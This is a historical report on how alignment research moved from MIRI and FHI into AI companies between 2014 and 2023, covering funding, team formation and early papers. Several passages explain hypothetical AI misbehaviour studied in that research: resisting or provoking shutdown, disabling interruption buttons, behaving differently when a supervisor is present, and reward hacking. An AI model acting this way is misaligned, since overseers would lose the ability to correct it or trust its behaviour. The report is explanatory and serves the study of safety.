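# How AI alignment research moved from independent institutes into AI companies, 2014–2023

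## Who did alignment research in 2014

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. In 2014 most of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, two small institutes funded by donations and grants. By 2023 the best-known alignment teams worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that build leading AI models.

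Alignment is part of technical AI safety, the wider field of technical work on preventing serious harm from AI. Capabilities research instead aims to make AI systems more powerful or useful. MIRI and FHI were independent institutes, meaning nonprofit or university bodies that study AI risk and do not build leading models. A safety team is a group inside an AI developer whose stated job is alignment or technical safety research.

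### The alignment problem

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Those values are hard to write down. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the standard example of a badly specified goal. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, with orders to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more by turning the Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory, and since its overseers would presumably object, it would also have a reason to stop them from interfering. Capping the order doesn't help much. If the owners ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, the system can never be quite certain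 that it has counted right. Every recount slightly raises the probability of success, so the plan most likely to succeed is to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that an AI could work out its intended goal without adopting it, so it might do something even if it were clever enough to see that nobody wanted it. People, for example, have long known what natural selection "intended" sex for, and they still use contraceptives. The argument relies on a picture of AI as an agent that always picks the action that scores highest on a fixed goal. Burden points out that people don't obviously behave like that, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

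### MIRI and its technical agenda

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its declared purpose in those years was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Some time in the 2000s (Burden could not determine when), the institute shifted its focus from hastening advanced AI to the dangers such AI would pose. It changed its name to MIRI in February 2013 according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, or in 2012 according to Burden.

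The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein joined that April, and Patrick LaVictoire became the fourth in March 2015. The institute raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. About a fifth came from the foundation of Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, including the money it put up to match other people's gifts. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and two other donors provided a $200,000 matching fund. The cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000 in Ripple, a currency he helped create.

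MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, drawn from the same year's filing, lists eight employees, $418,511 in spending on research and outreach, and $480,755 on management, including $107,971 in legal fees. That year the institute released 14 technical papers and reports. It also set up MIRIx, a network of 14 local groups in which mathematicians and computer scientists could work on MIRI's research problems.

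The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein shaped the direction of the field more than any other paper. They divided the problem into three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers set, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its designers fix the mistakes that the first version will certainly contain.

Most of Soares and Fallenstein's open questions concerned reliability, and they wanted to start with theory. One reason was an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, in which an evolutionary search program was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The program found a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found that solution.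 Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good test results are not enough for a system whose plans may go beyond anything its programmers imagined, and that people also need to understand why it should behave well.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but practical chess programs approximate this ideal player. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general. This required, for instance, a theory of how to assign probabilities when the uncertainty is about logic. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner who knows exactly how a complicated machine works also knows where a ball dropped into it will come out, but real reasoners can't work out everything that follows from what they know. MIRI later titled the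 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" is now the name for the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and stay correctable.

The shutdown problem belongs to the "stay correctable" part and needs very little mathematics. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In the toy version, the system has a shutdown button. The designer has to choose preferences that make the system shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

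Burden summarises why the simple settings fail. In an invented example of this failure, finishing the task is worth 10 points to the system.

- If shutdown is worth 0, a press costs the system 10 points, so it gains by disabling the button.
- If shutdown is worth 20, it gains by alarming its operators into pressing.
- If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the system looks indifferent. Now let it take a gamble that pays 20 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 10. Whenever the gamble starts to go badly, the system can provoke a shutdown and collect 10 instead of 0. The gamble is then worth (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, so reckless plans beat the safe one.

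Armstrong had a partial remedy, utility indifference, which tries to make an agent switch goals on demand without caring whether the switch happens, but nobody had a full solution. Any solution also has to carry over to new subsystems the agent builds and to changes it makes to itself. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced *Corrigibility*, ends by calling the problem "wide-open".

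People disputed from the beginning whether anyone could do this kind of work usefully so early. One reader, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong post that announced the agenda, doubted that a theory of safe machine intelligence could come before the capability itself. The reader wrote that safety and capability "must co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had granted in the agenda that practice has often run ahead of theory, but claimed that theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives. The two sides disagreed about whether researchers could learn the important facts about an advanced system by studying reasoning in general, or would need the particular machine to study.

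### FHI and *Superintelligence*

FHI had a broader subject, the long-term prospects of humanity, and AI became central to its work only gradually. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, the author James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the institute. In the early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a researcher there who warns that his history will not be unbiased, writes that the group took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

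The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created, gave FHI £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, or about £400,000 a year. From 2005 to 2016, the School supplied about 60% of FHI's funding, private donors supplied 20%, and the reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20% for research on systemic risk in insurance, which had little to do with AI. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. If both still held those posts at the end of 2014, the two institutes together had about five full-time technical researchers on the problem, although Bostrom and others at Oxford also worked on its philosophical side.

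FHI's main product of the period was a book that Bostrom began in 2009. He had planned to write about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but the chapter on AI grew much longer than he intended. He circulated an early manuscript at an FHI conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was brand new, spoke at the same conference, so at least one future developer of advanced AI had encountered these ideas well before they became widely known.

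The chapter became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Much of the book's argument rests on two theses. Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a smarter system won't necessarily have better goals (the orthogonality thesis). He also argues that systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on (instrumental convergence).

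Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, called it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. He credited the year's surge of public attention mostly to people outside MIRI. That seems fair, since MIRI's list of open problems was for the few people able to work on them, and Bostrom reached many more who might fund the work or take it up.

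### University centres and donors

Other groups joined these two. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its first executive director. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also an independent institute, launched at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, so the field was still growing at universities after the first companies had taken an interest.

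The donors changed more than the institutes did. Thiel and Tallinn were the key early funders, and Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015. Tallinn went on to give far more. His 2021 grants totaled $15–20 million, according to Timelines Wiki, and much of that was for AI safety. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began in 2014 and made its first round of research grants in 2015. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from that round, more than MIRI had raised from all its donors in 2014.

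Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works with the foundation Good Ventures, was the largest funder from 2016. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and by June 2022 it had given MIRI almost $15 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. In 2017 it also granted OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI that year. Some of the philanthropic money therefore went to an AI developer, which complicates the explanation that companies simply outbid charities.

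### Did the work move?

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 with the support of Musk and Sam Altman, and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Dario and Daniela Amodei set up Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI.

Burden notes that most of the work before 2014 was theoretical. Experiments multiplied afterwards, once deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until about the end of 2020, coined the term prosaic alignment for aligning advanced AI built with today's machine learning methods and no new insight into intelligence. Two of its techniques matter most for the rest of this report. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward signal learned from people's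 judgements of its outputs. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided.

The move of alignment research into companies could mean that the same people changed employers, or that a new and larger group grew up inside the companies while the institutes carried on. MIRI's spending rose about eightfold between 2014 and 2020, so the institutes did not simply empty out as the companies formed teams. Telling the two possibilities apart requires counting both people and papers. People are best counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time researchers make one. Papers are best counted by fractional credit, which divides each paper equally among the organisations behind it so that it counts only once.

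Four explanations compete:

- Alignment research came to depend on experiments with the most capable models, and the companies had the models.
- Researchers took company jobs on purpose, because they expected to influence how the most powerful systems turned out.
- The companies absorbed alignment research and changed what the word meant, towards work that also improved their products.
- MIRI and FHI declined for reasons of their own, and the companies' teams stood out more as a result.

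## How safety teams formed at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Counting the people who moved into the companies requires knowing when each company had a safety team. The dates are fairly easy to establish for DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's case is harder because it was a nonprofit for its first three years, so it isn't obvious whether someone who joined its safety team in 2017 had moved into a company.

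### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI the "number 1 risk" among technologies that could wipe out humanity, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had made the unusual demand that Google create an ethics board to oversee the safety of the technology, and Google agreed. The public learned of the board through a leak to the technology news site The Information, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. Early reports of the purchase, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, described the board as part of the deal.

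Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, was also an early investor in DeepMind. He told The Guardian that Google's offer wasn't the highest, and that DeepMind took it partly because of the promised board. But he said he hadn't seen the details of the negotiations.

DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about the board afterwards. In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the company had convened it and that its main purpose for now was to teach its members about the issues. A year later DeepMind still wouldn't say who sat on the board or what they discussed. The company was more open about a separate board for its health projects, which first met in June 2016 and planned four meetings a year and an annual statement. Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the main board, arguing that a body with long-term concerns should worry more about doing its job well than about doing it quickly. In October 2017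 DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit, but that wasn't the promised board either, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017).

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board ever changed a decision. It was an oversight committee, so its members don't belong in a count of alignment researchers.

### DeepMind's safety research

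In June 2016, DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong published one of DeepMind's first alignment papers. Armstrong had earlier worked on the shutdown problem with MIRI's researchers. Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research" (quoted in Pickles, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*). Armstrong also listed MIRI as an affiliation, and MIRI (2016) described him as a research associate. Splitting credit equally among the three affiliations would give DeepMind only a third of the paper, although one of the two authors worked at DeepMind.

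*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a bigger reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These shutdowns aren't meant to be part of the task, but the learning process treats them as if they were, so the robot learns to expect less reward from going outside and stays in.

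In a second example in the paper, an agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second place and get 1 per step, but its operators may interrupt it there. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

- Staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which adds up to 1.8.
- Moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, if nobody interrupts.
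- If the operators interrupt half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.75, even if they never interrupt again after the second step.

An agent that plans around interruptions will therefore stay put forever, although its designers would like it to move.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed solving this by overriding the agent's action during an interruption and leaving its rewards and observations unchanged. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so in the example above it would move.

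Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced action lowers Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the world has finitely many states, the agent can always get back from any of them, and interruptions leave it enough room to explore. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a simple modification.

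"Safely Interruptible Agents" proved that an idealised learner, far too powerful for anyone to build, can be safely interruptible in any deterministic computable world. The paper offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. The counterexample is fairly narrow. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it allows bad behaviour early in training, and the paper assumes that the designers have already written down the right reward, which MIRI's researchers expected to be very hard.

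In November 2017 DeepMind followed with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of test environments in which an agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, and one was also at the Australian National University. They included Legg, a co-founder of the company.

Each gridworld has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score that measures what the designers actually want. In one, the agent has to cross a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped. A stopped agent loses a point per step until the episode ends, which can take up to 100 steps. The agent can press a button to disable the interruptions, though this makes its walk slightly longer. Pressing the button earns the most reward, and the hidden score is meant to detect this behavior.

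Other gridworlds covered different failures:

- An agent gets its reward for reaching a goal, but the short route pushes a box into a corner, and it can't pull the box out again.
- An agent can cross a square that costs it points only if a supervisor is present. The authors compared this to the diesel cars that ran cleaner whenever they detected an emissions test.

Leike and colleagues ran two recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on all eight problems. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm could learn what the hidden score was. The gridworlds were so simple that failure in them was worrying, but success would have shown very little about systems in the real world.

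DeepMind clearly had a safety team by September 2018, when it started a public safety research blog, announced by Vika (2018) in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The first post divided the subject into specification (asking for the right thing), robustness (coping with surprises) and assurance (checking and controlling a system while it runs). In the essay *What just happened?*, a researcher who later joined OpenAI recalls Leike telling the DeepMind safety team in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, might be about six years away. The researcher thinks almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic to this view.

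By 2022 the group was called Technical AGI Safety and included two teams. The Alignment team ran many small projects at once, and each needed an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk. The Scalable Alignment team ran fewer, larger projects on DeepMind's biggest language models, working with the people who trained them. One of its main ideas was to have AI systems criticise each other's answers so that a human judge could spot mistakes. Legg later took charge of an AGI Safety Council, which works with the company's internal review group on extreme risks, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

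### OpenAI, 2015 to 2021

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015. Its backers included Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel (a MIRI donor), Amazon's cloud division and the Indian technology firm Infosys. Fortune (2015) put the total at $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become research director.

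OpenAI's safety work picked up in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki, and Dario Amodei ran the safety team. That year he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described safety problems that researchers could study with ordinary machine learning. John Schulman of OpenAI was a co-author. DeepMind based its box-pushing gridworld on one of the paper's problems, avoiding side effects.

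The two companies' safety researchers worked closely together. In 2017 they published a joint experiment on training agents from human preferences, and by about 2018 they had three similar proposals for scalable oversight. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving developed iterated amplification and debate at OpenAI, while Leike worked on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind.

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit". First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only a minority of its members could own a stake in the company. Irpan (2020) reports in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that investors and employees signed agreements putting OpenAI's principles before profit. He thought the cap was about what an early investor in a very good startup might make,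 so it wasn't much of a limit for most investors.

OpenAI said that OpenAI LP had around 100 employees at that point, divided between capabilities, safety and policy, but didn't publish the number in each group. Irpan lists the safety team on the for-profit side, along with the robotics and language teams. The nonprofit mostly kept educational programmes.

Most of OpenAI's safety team left around the end of 2020. Amodei and several others started Anthropic, while Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and led its alignment work from then on. His team worked on training AI systems with human feedback, and on training them to help people evaluate other systems and to do alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions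 better.

### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Sutskever, by then chief scientist, and Leike. Its goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview.

The reason for the new team was a weakness in RLHF, since people won't reliably be able to judge the outputs of a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists three steps for getting there:

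- Find a training method that still works when people can't judge the answers, partly by using AI to help them judge.
- Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
- Train some misaligned models on purpose, to see whether the checks catch them.

The promise that drew the most attention was OpenAI's commitment in July 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on superintelligence alignment over the next four years. The amount was fixed, so if the company's total compute later grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment had no exclusive claim to the compute. Leike still wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’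 AI* (2023).

Leike said that most of the earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment, and people from other parts of OpenAI came too. The announcement invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". OpenAI gave no head count. It kept separate staff for the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, so in 2023 "the safety team at OpenAI" could mean several groups. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024.

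### Anthropic

Anthropic started in 2021 as a for-profit company and built its own large language models. In 2022 it raised a very large investment round led by people from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), tested simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless.

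By 2023 Anthropic had two main lines of safety research. Chris Olah, who had also come from OpenAI, led the interpretability group, which studied what computations happen inside a neural network and hoped that researchers could one day check a model by looking inside it. The alignment researchers studied scalable oversight, how models generalise from their training, and how to deliberately produce dangerous behaviour in small models to study it early. Both groups worked on the company's own models.

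Anthropic's safety team is harder to define than DeepMind's or OpenAI's because Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company. Counting only its alignment and interpretability groups makes more sense than counting all employees, who included sales staff and engineers who made the models bigger.

### The teams side by side

The companies rarely published team sizes, so the size column below gives the nearest available figure. None of these figures is a count of full-time equivalents.

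| Year | Team | Leaders | Approximate size | First notable paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DeepMind safety researchers | Shane Legg, the most senior researcher involved | 8 authors on *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017 | *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), with FHI and MIRI |
| 2016 | OpenAI safety team | Dario Amodei | Part of a company of about 100 in March 2019 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with DeepMind |
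| 2021 | OpenAI alignment team | Jan Leike | No published figure | The InstructGPT paper (2022) |
| 2021 | Anthropic alignment and interpretability groups | Dario Amodei (company), Chris Olah (interpretability) | The Amodeis and several other founders at first | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) |
| 2022 | DeepMind Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | Rohin Shah (Alignment), Geoffrey Irving (Scalable Alignment) | No published figure | *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) |
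| 2023 | OpenAI Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Most of the earlier alignment team, plus others | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) |

The years for the first two rows are approximate. Neither company announced its first safety team the way OpenAI announced Superalignment, so 2016 is the year their safety research became visible.

### When did OpenAI become a company?

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Open Philanthropy could therefore fund it in 2017 like any other charity, but unlike MIRI and FHI, OpenAI aimed to build more capable AI.

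DeepMind was a company throughout this period, so its safety work counts as company research from 2016. There are at least three reasonable ways to decide when OpenAI counts as a company, and they give different dates for when a second company joined DeepMind in this work.

- If a company is any organisation that builds leading AI models, OpenAI counts from December 2015. DeepMind and OpenAI were then both doing safety research in 2016, and the shift starts that year.
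- If a company has to be able to make profits for investors, OpenAI counts from March 2019. Before that DeepMind was the only company of the three with a safety team, and the wider shift starts in 2019.
- If a company can't have a nonprofit in charge of it, OpenAI doesn't count at any time before 2024. DeepMind is then the only one until Anthropic opens, and the wider shift starts in 2021.

Suppose a researcher left a university institute for OpenAI in January 2017 and went to Anthropic in 2021. The date she moved into a company depends on how OpenAI is classified. She moved in 2017 if the test is what OpenAI built, in March 2019 (without changing jobs) if it is whether OpenAI could pay investors, and only on leaving for Anthropic if it is who controlled OpenAI. She worked for a company in 2023 under all three tests, so the choice matters much less for the end of the period than for the beginning.

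When OpenAI changed its legal structure in March 2019, Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about the nonprofit sector, wrote that it had apparently "switched sectors". But March 2019 is a poor date to use when counting company alignment researchers. OpenAI said its day-to-day work was not changing, and the safety team kept the same people and projects. A chart that used the legal date would show a sudden jump in company alignment research even though no researchers had moved.

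Control is also a poor test of whether alignment research was done inside a company. The nonprofit board governed OpenAI LP through 2023, but nearly everyone who did alignment research there worked for the for-profit company, alongside the people who built its products. OpenAI has since restructured again and given investors and employees almost three-quarters of control, according to Fortune (2026). The Superalignment team had already closed by then, so judging by control would lead to the strange conclusion that it was never inside a company.

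Classifying organisations by what they build avoids both problems. It also fits the meaning of "independent institute", a term that never described OpenAI. But it groups people who joined OpenAI in 2016 with people who joined Google. Those early recruits chose a charity that promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so their choice is weak evidence about whether company money drew researchers away from the institutes. The 2016 date works for measuring where alignment research happened, but any argument about pay or profit has to consider OpenAI's first three years separately.

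## The case that the research had to follow the models

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike each led safety or alignment work at OpenAI at some point between 2016 and 2023, and all three treated alignment as a branch of machine learning. Their view suggests that alignment became an experimental subject once advanced AI looked likely to come from scaled-up neural networks, and that researchers moved into companies because they had to work where the experiments were run.

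The explanation combines the claim that alignment researchers should run machine learning experiments with the claim that those experiments need the largest models, which only companies have. Christiano and Amodei published arguments for the first claim in 2016, but the full argument for the second came several years later.

### Starting from the AI that already exists

Christiano made his case in a November 2016 essay, while he was a PhD student. He thought people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of this "prosaic" AGI at more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible, he thought there was a significant chance it would arrive within 10 to 20 years.

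Christiano expected such a system to learn by reinforcement learning, and he worried about what it would learn to do. He imagined an organisation run by a profit-maximising system that might get very good at making and selling widgets, but also at influencing governments and extorting its rivals. Shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the system's hardware and reward signal and the law was strong enough to restrain it. Researchers knew how to make a system pursue a number that is easy to calculate, but they had no way to make it do what people wanted.

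He gave several reasons to start work immediately:

- Anyone who finds prosaic AGI plausible already knows roughly what it would look like, so it makes little sense to wait and see.
- The unknown details matter less than people might think. Suppose the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one that people eventually build. A researcher who bets on it will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance could make the work at most four times as productive.
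- Alignment research matters most if powerful AI arrives soon (he guessed about ten times more if it came within 15 years), and in that case it is more likely to resemble existing systems.
- If aligning prosaic AGI turned out to be impossible, strong evidence of this would help to persuade AI developers to change course.

This is a good argument for doing alignment research with machine learning but a weak one for joining a company. Christiano thought the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once prosaic AGI existed. He guessed that having the AI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient but wouldn't help people who had no idea how to proceed.

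### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Five months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had listed safety problems that they thought were ready for experiments. Amodei, who hadn't yet joined OpenAI, was at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with Chris Olah and Dan Mané. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Splitting the credit equally among the four organisations gives universities half. None of the six listed MIRI or FHI as an affiliation.

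Amodei and colleagues were interested in accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They explained their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** if the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it might just close its eyes.
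- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and people don't have time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** cleaning methods that are fine in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

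"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed mostly tiny experiments. In one, an agent would move a block through a toy room full of vases that nobody had told it to avoid. In another, an agent would learn a simple balancing task while seeing its reward in only 10% of its attempts. The most demanding was probably a speech recogniser that could tell when it was unsure about noisy or accented speech.

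MIRI's researchers had worked on some of the same problems as Amodei and colleagues. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had taken an evolved radio circuit as a reason to start with theory. Amodei and colleagues cited the same circuit as an example of reward hacking. Since most work on reward hacking had been theoretical, they recommended experiments that would cause the failure on purpose. They described MIRI's research as "more philosophical" than their own and said it hadn't focused much on modern machine learning. They also thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative.

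### Learning a goal from comparisons

In their discussion of scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues had suggested training agents on Atari games and robot movement with only a little human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this a year later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three of the six authors were from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. Their method became the basis of RLHF.

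Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. A person could score the robot's behaviour instead, but the agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for anyone to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the person would prefer, and the agent learned from those predictions.

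Their system repeated a loop:

1. The agent acts, and its policy (the network that chooses its actions) learns to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, or says that the two are equally good or impossible to compare.
4. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on learning from the new predictions.

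The reward model never sees a score from the person, only choices between clips, so it needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used a standard one that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Let a be the total reward that the model predicts for clip A, and b the total for clip B. The model's probability that the person prefers A is:

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

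where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

People make mistakes, so the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes the estimate to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The correction matters more when the model is very confident. If A's total is 10 points higher, the formula alone gives A a probability of 99.995%, and one careless click on B would push the model hard in the wrong direction. With the correction, the probability can't go above 95%.

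Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen clip. In the first example, the penalty is about 0.35 if the person picks A and 1.23 if the person picks B, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

The researchers first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent so they could check the results against it.

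- On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On one task human feedback worked better than comparisons generated from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.
- On seven Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. The agent learned a substantial amount in most of the games. In the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm that had the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback.

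The contractors usually took three to five seconds to answer, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. The agents received feedback on less than 1% of what they did. But the human-feedback results came from a single run per task, and one of the authors gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between the methods don't mean much.

Christiano and colleagues then tried behaviours that had no reward formula. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

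One failure relevant to the later debate about RLHF occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then trained the agent without further feedback. The reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

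Researchers had already been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years, and one had written a doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Texas at Austin. Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled up the method, from systems with about four moving parts to robots with dozens, and to games that the agent played from the screen.

### From video games to language models

The research then turned to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that people express complicated values in words, so a method for teaching machines what people want would have to work on text. All of them, including Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

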